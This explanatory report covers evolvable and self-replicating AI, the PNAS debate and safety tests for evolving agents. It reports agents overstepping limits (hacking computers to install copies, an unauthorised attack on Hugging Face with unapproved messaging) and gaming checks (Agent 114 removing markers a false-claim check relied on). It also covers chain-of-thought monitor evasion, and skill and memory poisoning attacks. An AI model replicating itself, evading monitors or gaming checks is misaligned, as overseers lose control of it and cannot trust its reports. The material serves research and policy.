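The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario, but *Evolvable AI* lists it among the techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because its agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that researchers still chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

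Publishing a model's weights makes its development more like evolution in an ecosystem, because anyone can then easily copy and modify it. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, much as medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that the variety of the AI breeders' aims makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one harmful direction.

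Selection by many breeders isn't the same as blind selection, but it does weaken control. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Someone still has to start each copy, and that last control disappears only if agents can find computers and start copies by themselves.

The paper also argues that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Selecting sheep for their wool doesn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to get around a restriction, so greater ability could make it harder to control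 even if it gains no desire to escape.

### Parasites in Tierra

The paper's evidence for what happens without a breeder comes largely from digital evolution, and the best-known example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote in 1990. *The Artificial Life Lesson*, an essay on the blog adaptivesoftware, describes how it worked. Ray put a single 80-instruction program into a simulated computer, where it only copied itself into free memory. The simulation gave each program turns on the processor, introduced random mutations, and deleted programs when the memory filled up. Nobody scored the programs or set them a task.

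Shorter programs soon appeared and had an advantage because they took less time to copy. If copying time is proportional to length, a program of 60 instructions makes four copies while the original makes three. Parasites appeared next, which had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They couldn't take over because they needed neighbours that still had those instructions. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

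Karl Sims's falling creatures exploited a goal that a researcher had set, whereas these parasites arose in Tierra, which had no such goal. The paper concludes that selfish copying reliably produces "cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation, even in very simple systems".

Tierra is good evidence that parasitism requires neither intelligence nor intention, but weaker evidence about language-model agents. Ray chose the instructions so that a mutated program would usually still run, while most random changes to ordinary software break it. Tierra's programs could use their neighbours' code freely, whereas passwords and permissions usually separate real computers. A program of 80 instructions is also far easier to copy than a language model, whose weights can take up 100 gigabytes.

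### How inherited learning could speed up evolution

Animals mostly can't use their genes to pass on what they learn. AI agents can pass on their memories, tools and edited code directly, so a useful change doesn't have to wait for a chance mutation. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. "The potential speed of AI evolution is deeply alarming," Steels said in an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. Agents could also take useful code from unrelated systems, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages.

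Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a mathematical model of the difference this makes. Each generation faces one of two conditions, the first with probability *p*. A share *f* of each lineage takes an action that succeeds only in the first condition, and the rest take an action that succeeds only in the second. Those who choose wrongly have no offspring. A lineage grows fastest when *f* = *p*, because if everyone made the likelier choice, the lineage would die out the first time the other condition occurred. For any other *f*, the average loss per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

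*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose the environment changes so that *p* is 0.8, while nearly everyone still has an *f* of 0.5. Then *R* is about 0.19, and a lineage with the right behaviour gains on the others by a factor of about 1.21 per generation. If it starts as one in a million, natural selection takes about 72 generations to bring it to half the population. Suppose instead that each generation learns enough to close a fifth of the gap between *f* and *p*, and passes on what it learned. After ten generations everyone has an *f* of about 0.77, even if nobody had the right behaviour at the start.

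In a third version of the model, agents also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. These agents adapt fastest of all, as long as they learn well enough. Trying more variants always helps, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a ceiling.

The same speed is a problem if the agents judge their variants by the wrong standard, because Lo and Zhao prove that more searching then only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can correct the population, since it acts on actual outcomes rather than the agents' judgements, but this may take a long time. The model has only two actions, and how fast real agents would adapt depends on how well they learn. Agents can also pass on bad lessons, such as the one learned by the customer-service agent that granted refunds to get good ratings.

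### What is a major transition?

In 1995, Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions, which they defined mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. Often, things that had reproduced independently could then do so only as parts of a larger whole. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives the example of the complex cell, which most likely arose when at least one bacterium joined with another kind of microbe. *Evolvable AI* suggests that AI could bring about another such transition, a possible "Life 2.0".

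Whether this would count as a major evolutionary transition depends on the definition. Critics objected that the original list of transitions included human language, although people didn't merge into a larger organism when they began to speak. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, therefore separates changes in how information is passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Agents that inherit what their predecessors learned might meet the looser definition. To meet the stricter one, a group of agents, or people together with their AI, would have to reproduce as a single unit, but agents could do serious harm without meeting either definition.

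### Can language models evolve?

Copying alone doesn't produce evolution, because selection can't favour one of two identical copies. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways a language model might have offspring that differ from it.

The simplest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that holds its weights. Copying takes little compute and is exact, so the copies don't vary. In most of the experiments, a tiny model instead wrote out a short program that trained a new model to write out the same program. Any character the new model got wrong became a mutation.

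In the first version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the mutants could reproduce because nearly any change broke the code. Hintze then added lines of text that the computer ignores. One mutant had a misspelling in those lines and passed it on to all 20 of its offspring, so harmless mutations could be inherited.

To test whether selection would work, Hintze started a population of 100 with a version that rarely copied itself correctly but had settings that could mutate without breaking the program. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among an organism's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%, mostly because of two mutations that spread through the population. Another lineage evolved a perfect strategy for a simple block-catching game in 107 steps.

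Information decayed when selection didn't act on it. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 steps, copying errors had changed 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

Hintze also tried letting models copy their weights with small random changes. The surviving models' average success rate on the block-catching game rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and another 12 stopped evolving. In each of those 12, a change had disabled the line of code that mutated the weights. Models with this change took over because they never had broken offspring, but their exact copying left no variation for selection to act on.

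These models had at most about 1.2 million parameters. For a more realistic test, Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 600 million parameters, train a child on its own output. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Hintze estimates that training 100 better children would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, and concludes that evolving a population of good copies isn't currently feasible. That much time would stop a hobbyist, but 100 such cards would train a generation in about 16 days.

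Exact copying of weights doesn't rule out evolution in agents either, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its prompts, memories and tools. If a copy inherits these and keeps changing them, agents with identical weights can differ and pass on their differences. A model could also copy its weights and then train the copy further on data that it inherits and varies. Hintze considers this the most likely route left for large models, but didn't test it.

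### Can AI models copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, notes that the gains came only in controlled, simplified environments.

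The tests cover separate skills, such as obtaining computing power, rather than the whole process. A model that succeeds at each of five necessary steps 60% of the time, with no retries, would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

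In May 2026, Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that several models broke into vulnerable computers and installed working copies of themselves, which could do the same again. The success rate of the best models rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

The 81% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which can't access its own weights, so it installed an open model called Qwen instead. This shows considerable skill at hacking, but the copies weren't Claude's offspring, so if Claude got better at it, there would be more copies of Qwen but no more of Claude. Qwen did copy its own weights, and in one run it moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India.

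Palisade had told the agents to replicate and had told them which computers to attack, and those computers had weak defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He also thought a company would probably notice an intruder sending 100 gigabytes through its network each time it reached a new computer.

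Smaller models would be harder to notice. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them, while some larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match this by the end of 2026. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments don't show self-replication.

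### Do present systems meet the conditions for evolution?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that would together allow a system of agents to evolve. They propose using them to decide when regulators should step in. On the evidence so far, present systems compare as follows:

| Property | Under human control | Outside human control |
|---|---|---|
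| Copying | People start new copies all the time | Open models can do it in tests against weak defences |
| Inheritance | New versions keep their predecessors' code or memories | Possible if copies take their memories with them |
| Variation | Some agents rewrite their own prompts, memories and tools | The same changes could continue after an escape |
| Selection | Benchmarks, user ratings and sales | Would begin if inherited differences affected how fast agents spread |
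| Access to computers and other resources | People provide it | Agents struggled to get and keep it in AISI's tests |

Each of the five properties exists in some system, but this evidence doesn't show all of them together in agents outside human control. AISI and Palisade measured whether models could copy themselves, but not whether the copies came to differ in ways that helped some spread.

An incident in July 2026 shows why copying and evolution need separate evidence. During a security test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part and that agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. One reader of Boudry's essay on the debate took the attack as a sign that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI was collapsing.

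The attack is a serious failure of control, but agents can act together, and even start new agents, without evolving. To show that the agents evolved, investigators would have to find that agents passed on some difference and that this difference affected which agents were copied. METR's findings about the number of agents and their messages don't establish either. Investigators could start by comparing the prompts and memories of the agents that were copied most with those of the rest.

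### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry published a short version of his objections in *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry answered them in an essay.

**How near is the danger?** The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas people have controlled AI's development from the start. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew before the pandemic how such diseases could arise, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed all the routes in advance, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic.

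Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without an explicit instruction to do so. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. The evidence supports their claim that the ability to copy is growing, but no uncontrolled evolution has been shown, which supports Boudry. His estimate that dangerous traits would take thousands or even millions of generations to evolve is less convincing, since parasites appeared in Tierra within hours. A desire for power is presumably much more complicated than parasitism, but agents could also inherit improvements that earlier agents had designed.

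**Does deception need an evolved interest?** Boudry supports his view that deployed models have no stake in deception by comparing them with animals. A moth whose wing markings fool predators doesn't know it is deceiving them, but its genes have an interest in the deception because they spread if it works. He thinks a language model only imitates the deceptive people in its training data. Müller and colleagues think the origin matters less, because deception of either kind gives an AI influence over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate.

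Whether an AI had an interest in giving a false report makes no difference to the person who acts on it, but it matters more for predicting whether deception will spread. Boudry notes that companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception currently seems to reduce a model's chance of being copied. But this applies only to deception the companies detect.

**Is it enough to judge AI by its behaviour?** Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour because they can't fully understand its inner workings. Behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that relying on behaviour carries some risk, but repeats his point that breeders succeeded without knowing any genetics.

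The comparison with breeding leaves out the scale at which people use AI. A dog with a rare fault can bite only the people near it, but an agent can be copied many times, and every copy has the same fault. Suppose an agent fails disastrously in one of every 10,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If copies of the agent then carry out a million tasks, they will fail about 100 times.

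Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society.

Boudry answers that caution can also lead to deaths. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which left countries burning more fossil fuel. He also blames it for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, when COVID-19 caused far more of them. He accepts that a stricter standard might suit risks that are truly catastrophic and irreversible, but doubts that AI experts alone can judge whether AI poses such a risk.

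The Rio Declaration is more moderate than the rule in the reply, because its term "cost-effective" requires some weighing of costs. The disagreement matters less for self-replicating agents than for AI in general. Both sides want to ban the release of such agents, and a ban on agents that copy themselves without permission would sacrifice much less than a ban on useful technology. The choice of standard would matter more for a proposal to restrict evolutionary search in laboratories, because that search has real benefits.

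### What if some agents escaped?

Boudry thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will get loose at some point, by accident or because someone releases it. *Evolvable AI* warns that attempts to remove it could then make it harder to control. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and an imperfect defence could likewise favour the agents that are best at avoiding it.

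Boudry agrees, but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Hackers and security companies have been in an arms race for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He also expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down the rest. This is reassuring about human extinction, but not about lesser disasters, since a disease can kill a large part of a population without wiping it out.

Escaped agents might keep the good habits that developers trained into them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. But in Hintze's experiments, the models gradually lost facts that didn't help them reproduce, which gives some reason for doubt. Agents that copied their weights exactly wouldn't lose their training this way, but changes to their memories and prompts could still weaken it.

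Exact copying would also help defenders. A defence that stopped one copy should stop the others, whereas a varied population might include some that could get past it. But even identical copies could be hard to remove. Zhou and Freeman expect that AI spreading across household devices might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point at which to shut it off.

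## What must be checked when agents change from one generation to the next?

A safety test applies only to the version of an agent that took it. If the agent then writes a new tool or stores new memories, people are using a version that nobody has tested. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps adapting while it works has no final version to certify.

Testing each new version helps, but what the test reveals depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. The agent in the earlier example gives 380 safe answers out of 400 and loses 1% of its compliance per generation. Comparing it with its parent could easily miss the loss, but comparing it with its ancestor ten generations back would show a difference of about 36 answers, which almost certainly isn't chance. Lin and colleagues therefore want testers to follow whole lineages, and say that current evaluation methods don't.

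An agent can also have a fault that doesn't show in its behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe SkillMisevo-Bench, which tests agents that write reusable instructions, or skills, from their own experience. All 21 of the evolved set-ups wrote unsafe skills, but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. The other six might have passed a behavioural test, although a different task could have triggered their unsafe skills. Testers therefore need to inspect what an agent has stored as well as what it does.

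### Why large searches strain any test

A test that misses 1% of unsafe agents may be good enough for checking a single agent. But suppose a search produces 500 unsafe candidates and tests each one independently. The chance that the test catches them all is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

so the chance that at least one passes is about 99.3%. On average, five pass. To bring the chance of any passing down to 5%, the test could miss only about one unsafe agent in 10,000.

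Candidates in a real search are often related, so their results aren't independent. In the extreme case, all 500 inherit the same fault, and the test detects it either in all of them or in none. The average number that pass is still five, but there is a 99% chance that none passes and a 1% chance that all 500 do.

The chance that the search ends with an unsafe agent depends on more than these figures, because a search favours high scorers. If 500 safe candidates also pass, an agent picked at random from the 505 survivors has about a 1% chance of being unsafe. But if the five unsafe agents save time by skipping a safety check, they may score near the top, and the search will then use them as parents.

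A second test would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. An unsafe candidate would then have a one in 10,000 chance of passing both, and the chance that at least one of the 500 did so would be about 5%. It would help less if both tests missed the same kind of fault, as in the earlier screening example.

### Making safety a condition of entry

A search can treat safety as a penalty, which subtracts points for unsafe behaviour, or as a condition, which excludes unsafe candidates whatever they score. If a safe agent scores 90 and an unsafe one scores 97, the unsafe agent still wins by 92 to 90 after a five-point penalty, but a condition would exclude it. The weights in the Stability Score similarly allowed higher output to offset violence.

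Chen and colleagues propose a gate that first checks whether an update meets requirements on its source, permissions, privacy and cost, and whether people can undo it. Only updates that pass are then ranked by usefulness. The Darwin Gödel Machine already has a similar gate for competence, which discards any child agent that can no longer edit code. A safety check could run at the same point.

A condition still covers only the harms its designer thought of. Lehman considers it unrealistic to list every harm in advance, and notes that most simulated test environments contain nothing valuable for a robot to break. An agent can pass a safety test in such an environment because it had nothing to damage.

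A strict safety condition could also end a lineage whose later members would have been both safe and capable. The best lineage in the Darwin Gödel Machine included agents that scored lower than their parents, so rejecting all such agents would have ended it. If safety reduces performance, the highest-scoring agents that pass may also be the ones that only just meet the safety requirement. Designers can allow for this by making the requirement stricter than they need.

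Chen and colleagues present their full gate as a requirement for future systems, not as a defence that anyone has shown to work.

### An evaluator that the agent can't change

An evolutionary search can remove an agent's safety checks if they are part of the code the agent may edit. A filter that slows the agent down or blocks some high-scoring answers lowers its score, so a copy without the filter scores higher. Lin and colleagues point out that safety code inside an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has no more protection than any other code. They want essential safety rules kept where the search cannot modify them, much as computer hardware stops programs from overwriting protected memory.

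Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark and search rules out of the agents' control, and also used a sandbox, monitoring and manual checks.

Even so, Agent 114 defeated the hidden check for false claims by removing the markers that the check relied on. An evaluator that the agent can't edit is therefore not enough if the agent produces the evidence that the evaluator reads. In this case, the sandbox could have kept its own record of which commands ran.

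Chen and colleagues think some checks can be visible to an agent, because it may need to know which tools it is allowed to use and when to stop. But they want the agent to be unable to alter audit logs, recovery records and the passwords for security systems. Developers also have to test that barrier. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

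The evaluator may change during a search, as the reviewer in the Red Queen Gödel Machine does. A higher score could then mean that the agent has improved or that the evaluator has become more lenient. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the evaluator's version with each result and keeping a fixed set of safety questions for comparison.

### Tests that the search never uses

A search can produce agents that suit its particular tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did on Polyglot. Safety tests can mislead in the same way, so developers need some that they don't use to choose candidates.

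Such a test loses value if developers reuse it repeatedly. Suppose they run the search above, use a new test to reject the unsafe survivors, and start again whenever they don't like the result. The chance that an unsafe agent passes both tests is about 5% in one search, but about 63% over 20 searches of the same size. Repeating the process turns the final test into another stage of selection, even though no program uses it to rank candidates.

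Fresh questions avoid this problem but make it harder to compare generations, because a change in the score could come from the questions. Developers can track change over time with a fixed set that they never use for selection, and check the agent they intend to release with a new set.

Chen and colleagues propose measuring "boundary drift", the difference between an agent's original answers to a fixed set of safety questions and its current ones. This can reveal changes that don't show up in an average score. If an agent corrects three wrong decisions but gets three previously correct ones wrong, its overall score stays the same even though six decisions have changed. Someone still has to judge whether the changes matter. Nobody has yet established this measure across different studies.

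### Keeping monitoring signals out of selection

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use automated monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Cheating is easier to catch when the model writes that it plans to cheat.

A search that rejects every candidate whose reasoning mentions cheating favours honest candidates, but also those that cheat without writing it down. In the screening example, a monitor that recognised only open faults would catch 90% of the unsafe agents at the start, but only about 8% of those left after two rounds of rejection.

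When a monitor raises a warning, developers can stop the run and look for the cause, such as a loophole in a coding test. This selects less strongly on the monitor's warnings than rejecting every candidate that triggers one. But developers who keep adjusting the training until the monitor finds nothing are also selecting on its warnings.

OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, though the company had found earlier exceptions. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reports that limited accidental grading had affected some released models, but found no clear evidence that their reasoning had become harder to monitor. A reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. This is mildly reassuring about small mistakes, but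 a long search that deliberately selected against suspicious reasoning would create far more pressure toward reasoning that is hard to monitor.

### Ancestry records and rollback

If testers find a fault, they need to know when it appeared and which other agents have it. An ancestry record helps them trace this by listing each agent's parent and the change that produced the agent. Developers who have also saved copies of earlier agents can use the record to go back to a version without the fault, which is called rollback.

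Suppose testers examine generation 40 and find a fault that first appeared in generation 25. Going back to generation 24 removes the fault, but also 16 generations of improvements. Developers could put the useful changes back one at a time, though each combination would be a new agent that needs testing.

They would also have to check every other descendant of generation 25. Parentage alone may not identify all the affected agents, because in the Mendel Gödel Machine an agent can study another lineage's work and write its own version of what it finds. The record should therefore also list what each agent saw when it made a change. The program that runs the search should keep this record, because agents may edit their own notes until people can hardly follow them.

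Deleting the original cause of a harmful change may not remove its effects. Chen and colleagues report an attack called SkillJack, in which planted records lead an agent to write a harmful skill. After researchers deleted the records, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through such skills still succeeded. Rolling back the agent also can't recall an email it has sent or reverse a payment it has made.

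There is little evidence on rollback. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks and defence studies that Chen and colleagues compare, none tests it directly and two cover it in part. Lin and colleagues studied two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found that neither had a version-controlled way to undo what it had learned.

### Limiting what agents may inherit

Developers can also restrict what one version passes to the next. For example, a new version might keep facts that its predecessor learned but not passwords or permission to spend money. Such limits can be hard to enforce because agents summarise what they store. An agent might shorten "A customer said that refunds need no approval" to "Refunds need no approval", and the later agent can't tell that the claim came from a customer, who had no authority to make the rule.

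Chen and colleagues report tests of several defences that control what an agent stores or reuses:

| Defence | What researchers measured | Without it | With it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels showing what each memory may authorise | Unauthorised actions | 16.9% | 0.0% | None found: task success was 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them |
| A defensive prompt when an agent reads and rewrites a skill | Attack measure across six models | 20.3% to 41.8% | At most 1.8% | Agents copied harmless helper code less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points |
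| A rule that evidence for a skill must come from varied sources | Planted skills accepted | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | Uncertain, because the test on harmless material was small |
| Checks on memories that agents store and share | Attack success on two benchmarks | 38.2% and 34.7% | 0.9% and 0.2% | Not given |

The evidence of little downside is strongest for the labels. The researchers gave agents the same claim from sources with different authority to isolate the effect of the source. A structured label helped more than a written note of the source. But the test used 350 pairs of cases, and even with no failures in 350, the true failure rate could be nearly 1%. The test also followed each memory only from storage to one later action, not through many generations.

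The defensive prompt was less reliable in some further tests, where the attack measure reached 6.7%. How much it impairs the agents' work is also unclear, because the study recorded whether agents submitted a solution within 15 steps, not whether the solution was correct. The rule about varied sources could fail if attackers coordinated to make their material appear to come from several places.

The last three rows concern attacks, so they give little indication of whether the same defences would slow the loss of safety that Shao and colleagues found in agents that nobody had attacked.

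Checking each inherited item separately can miss dangerous combinations. For example, if one skill reads private files and another sends messages, an agent with both could leak the files. Chen and colleagues describe ChainGuard, which compares a new skill with those already installed and blocks it if together they would complete a harmful sequence.

### Which changes need a person's approval?

Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on OpenClaw, all of which had persisted in Hermes. OpenClaw held every proposed change in a queue for the user's consent. The researchers count this as a 100% block rate, but they report no decisions by users, so the experiment doesn't show that users would have rejected the changes.

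Hermes also has an automated scanner for skills that users install from a shared hub. It blocked one of the 40 attacks and flagged three others in some runs. The paper's conclusion says the scanner blocked five of eight, but doesn't explain the difference. Skills that Hermes wrote for itself didn't go through the scanner.

People might not have done much better than the scanner. In one case, Hermes turned an instruction to steal a login token into a function that looked like an ordinary token check but sent the tokens to an outside address. A user who read only the function's name and description would have had little reason to object. Automated reviewers can make a similar mistake. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, some reviewers recognised that an action was risky but approved it because the system had presented an attacker's text as the user's own request.

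The number of review requests also matters, because Lehman warns that people who choose between evolved candidates get bored and tired. If a search makes 500 changes and each takes five minutes to review, one person needs about 42 hours. If only 25 of them affect permissions, safety checks or the ability to send data outside, reviewing only those takes about two hours. The program that sorts the changes must be outside the agent's control, or the agent could put a dangerous change in the group that nobody reviews.

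Developers could also limit permissions in advance. Chen and colleagues describe a mathematical model in which a user's approval sets a fixed ceiling on what an agent may do. They prove that nothing the agent produces can raise this ceiling, assuming that the system checks every action and the agent can't tamper with the monitor. The proof doesn't determine where the ceiling should be.

Reviewers also need to see everything that has changed since the last version a person approved. If they see only the latest edit, an agent could gain access to a folder in one generation, to the internet in the next, and to a password in a third, with each request looking reasonable by itself.

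## Do laws and company rules cover agents that change or copy themselves?

The law usually treats a product as finished once somebody has approved it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, allows some room for AI systems that keep changing, but developers have to set limits on those changes in advance. The Act doesn't ban agents from copying themselves, and AI companies' safety rules focus more on automated AI research than on copying.

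### When a changed system needs a new assessment

The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider, generally the company that developed it, needs a conformity assessment to check that the system meets requirements for accuracy, human oversight, risk management and the like. Some providers can do the assessment themselves, while others need an outside body to do it.

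A "substantial modification" makes the system legally new, so it needs another assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment. It must also either affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or give the system a different purpose.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory note in the Act, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording fits a system that adjusts its predictions to new data better than one that gives itself new functions.

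These rules don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

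The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. FDA guidance recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must not alter the device's intended use.

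### An agent that rewrites its tools every week

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. Every week the agent rewrites the tools it uses to read patients' records and calculate their risk. The developer can't list these tools in advance, but it can allow the agent to change only how it reads records and calculates risk, and require each new tool to catch at least 90% of the emergencies in a fixed set of past cases.

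| Week | What the agent does | Under the EU AI Act | Under an FDA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Writes a new tool for reading blood tests, which catches 92% of emergencies | Exempt if setting limits counts as determining changes in advance | Allowed if the plan describes this kind of change specifically enough |
| 9 | Starts using a tool that catches only 87% | Probably a substantial modification | Outside the plan, so probably needs a new application |
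| 14 | Starts recommending drug doses | A new purpose, so a substantial modification | A new use, so needs a new application |

The change in week 3 does the least harm but is the hardest to classify. The EU's guidelines could require developers to describe each change, or could allow them to set limits on the results instead. The FDA prefers a few specific changes, so open-ended permission to write tools would be difficult to approve.

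Schnurr points out that providers can choose how much the first assessment covers. A provider that describes wide limits will need fewer assessments later, though it should have to test more at the start. A new assessment needn't repeat tests on parts of the system that the change didn't affect. Even so, if an assessment took a month, an agent that changed every week would be about four versions ahead when the assessment finished.

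Small changes can also add up. If the agent catches 96% of emergencies at first and loses 0.3 percentage points a week, it will still meet the 90% limit after 20 weeks, but it will miss ten emergencies in every 100 instead of four. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, although this would increase the cost of compliance.

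An update can also affect systems that nobody has changed. If the agent starts giving lower risk scores, another program that uses those scores may raise fewer alarms. For high-risk classification, the Commission's draft guidelines treat agents that act together for a high-risk purpose as one system. Regulators would still have to decide whether an update to one part counts as a substantial modification of the whole system.

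### Who is responsible for a change that nobody ordered?

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the developer sends out an update that makes the agent recommend doses, the developer remains responsible. If hospital staff reconfigure the agent to do this, the hospital becomes the provider. But if the agent starts recommending doses by itself, it is unclear under the Act who is responsible. The developer designed the agent to rewrite its tools, and the hospital supplied the data and let it run.

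Responsibility is even less clear for general-purpose assistants, which usually haven't had a conformity assessment. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company that creates an agent to sift CVs can become a provider. But a manager might ask an assistant only for help with hiring, and the assistant might then write its own tool to rank applicants. Schnurr thinks the Act is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. There is no assessed version to compare them with, and the original developer may never find out what has changed.

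The Act doesn't cover most research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore run an evolutionary search in a laboratory that produces thousands of self-modifying agents without assessing each one. The high-risk rules would apply to the version it sells, and under them the company would have to document how it developed that version.

### What the EU requires on copying

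The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, but self-replication isn't one of them.

The EU deals with copying more directly in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Those who do must assess the risk that people will lose control of a model, and the code lists self-replication, self-improvement and automated AI research as possible sources of this risk. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable and at what point it will act.

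Companies that follow the code must also decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each serious risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Specific people would therefore be responsible for responding if a model gained the ability to copy itself.

Outsiders can't easily check whether companies do this well. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how they changed their practices afterwards. In an open letter, campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify these declarations and, if necessary, fine companies or remove models from the market.

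### What company thresholds trigger

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats copying separately from self-improvement, which is a "tracked" category with two thresholds. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a good mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

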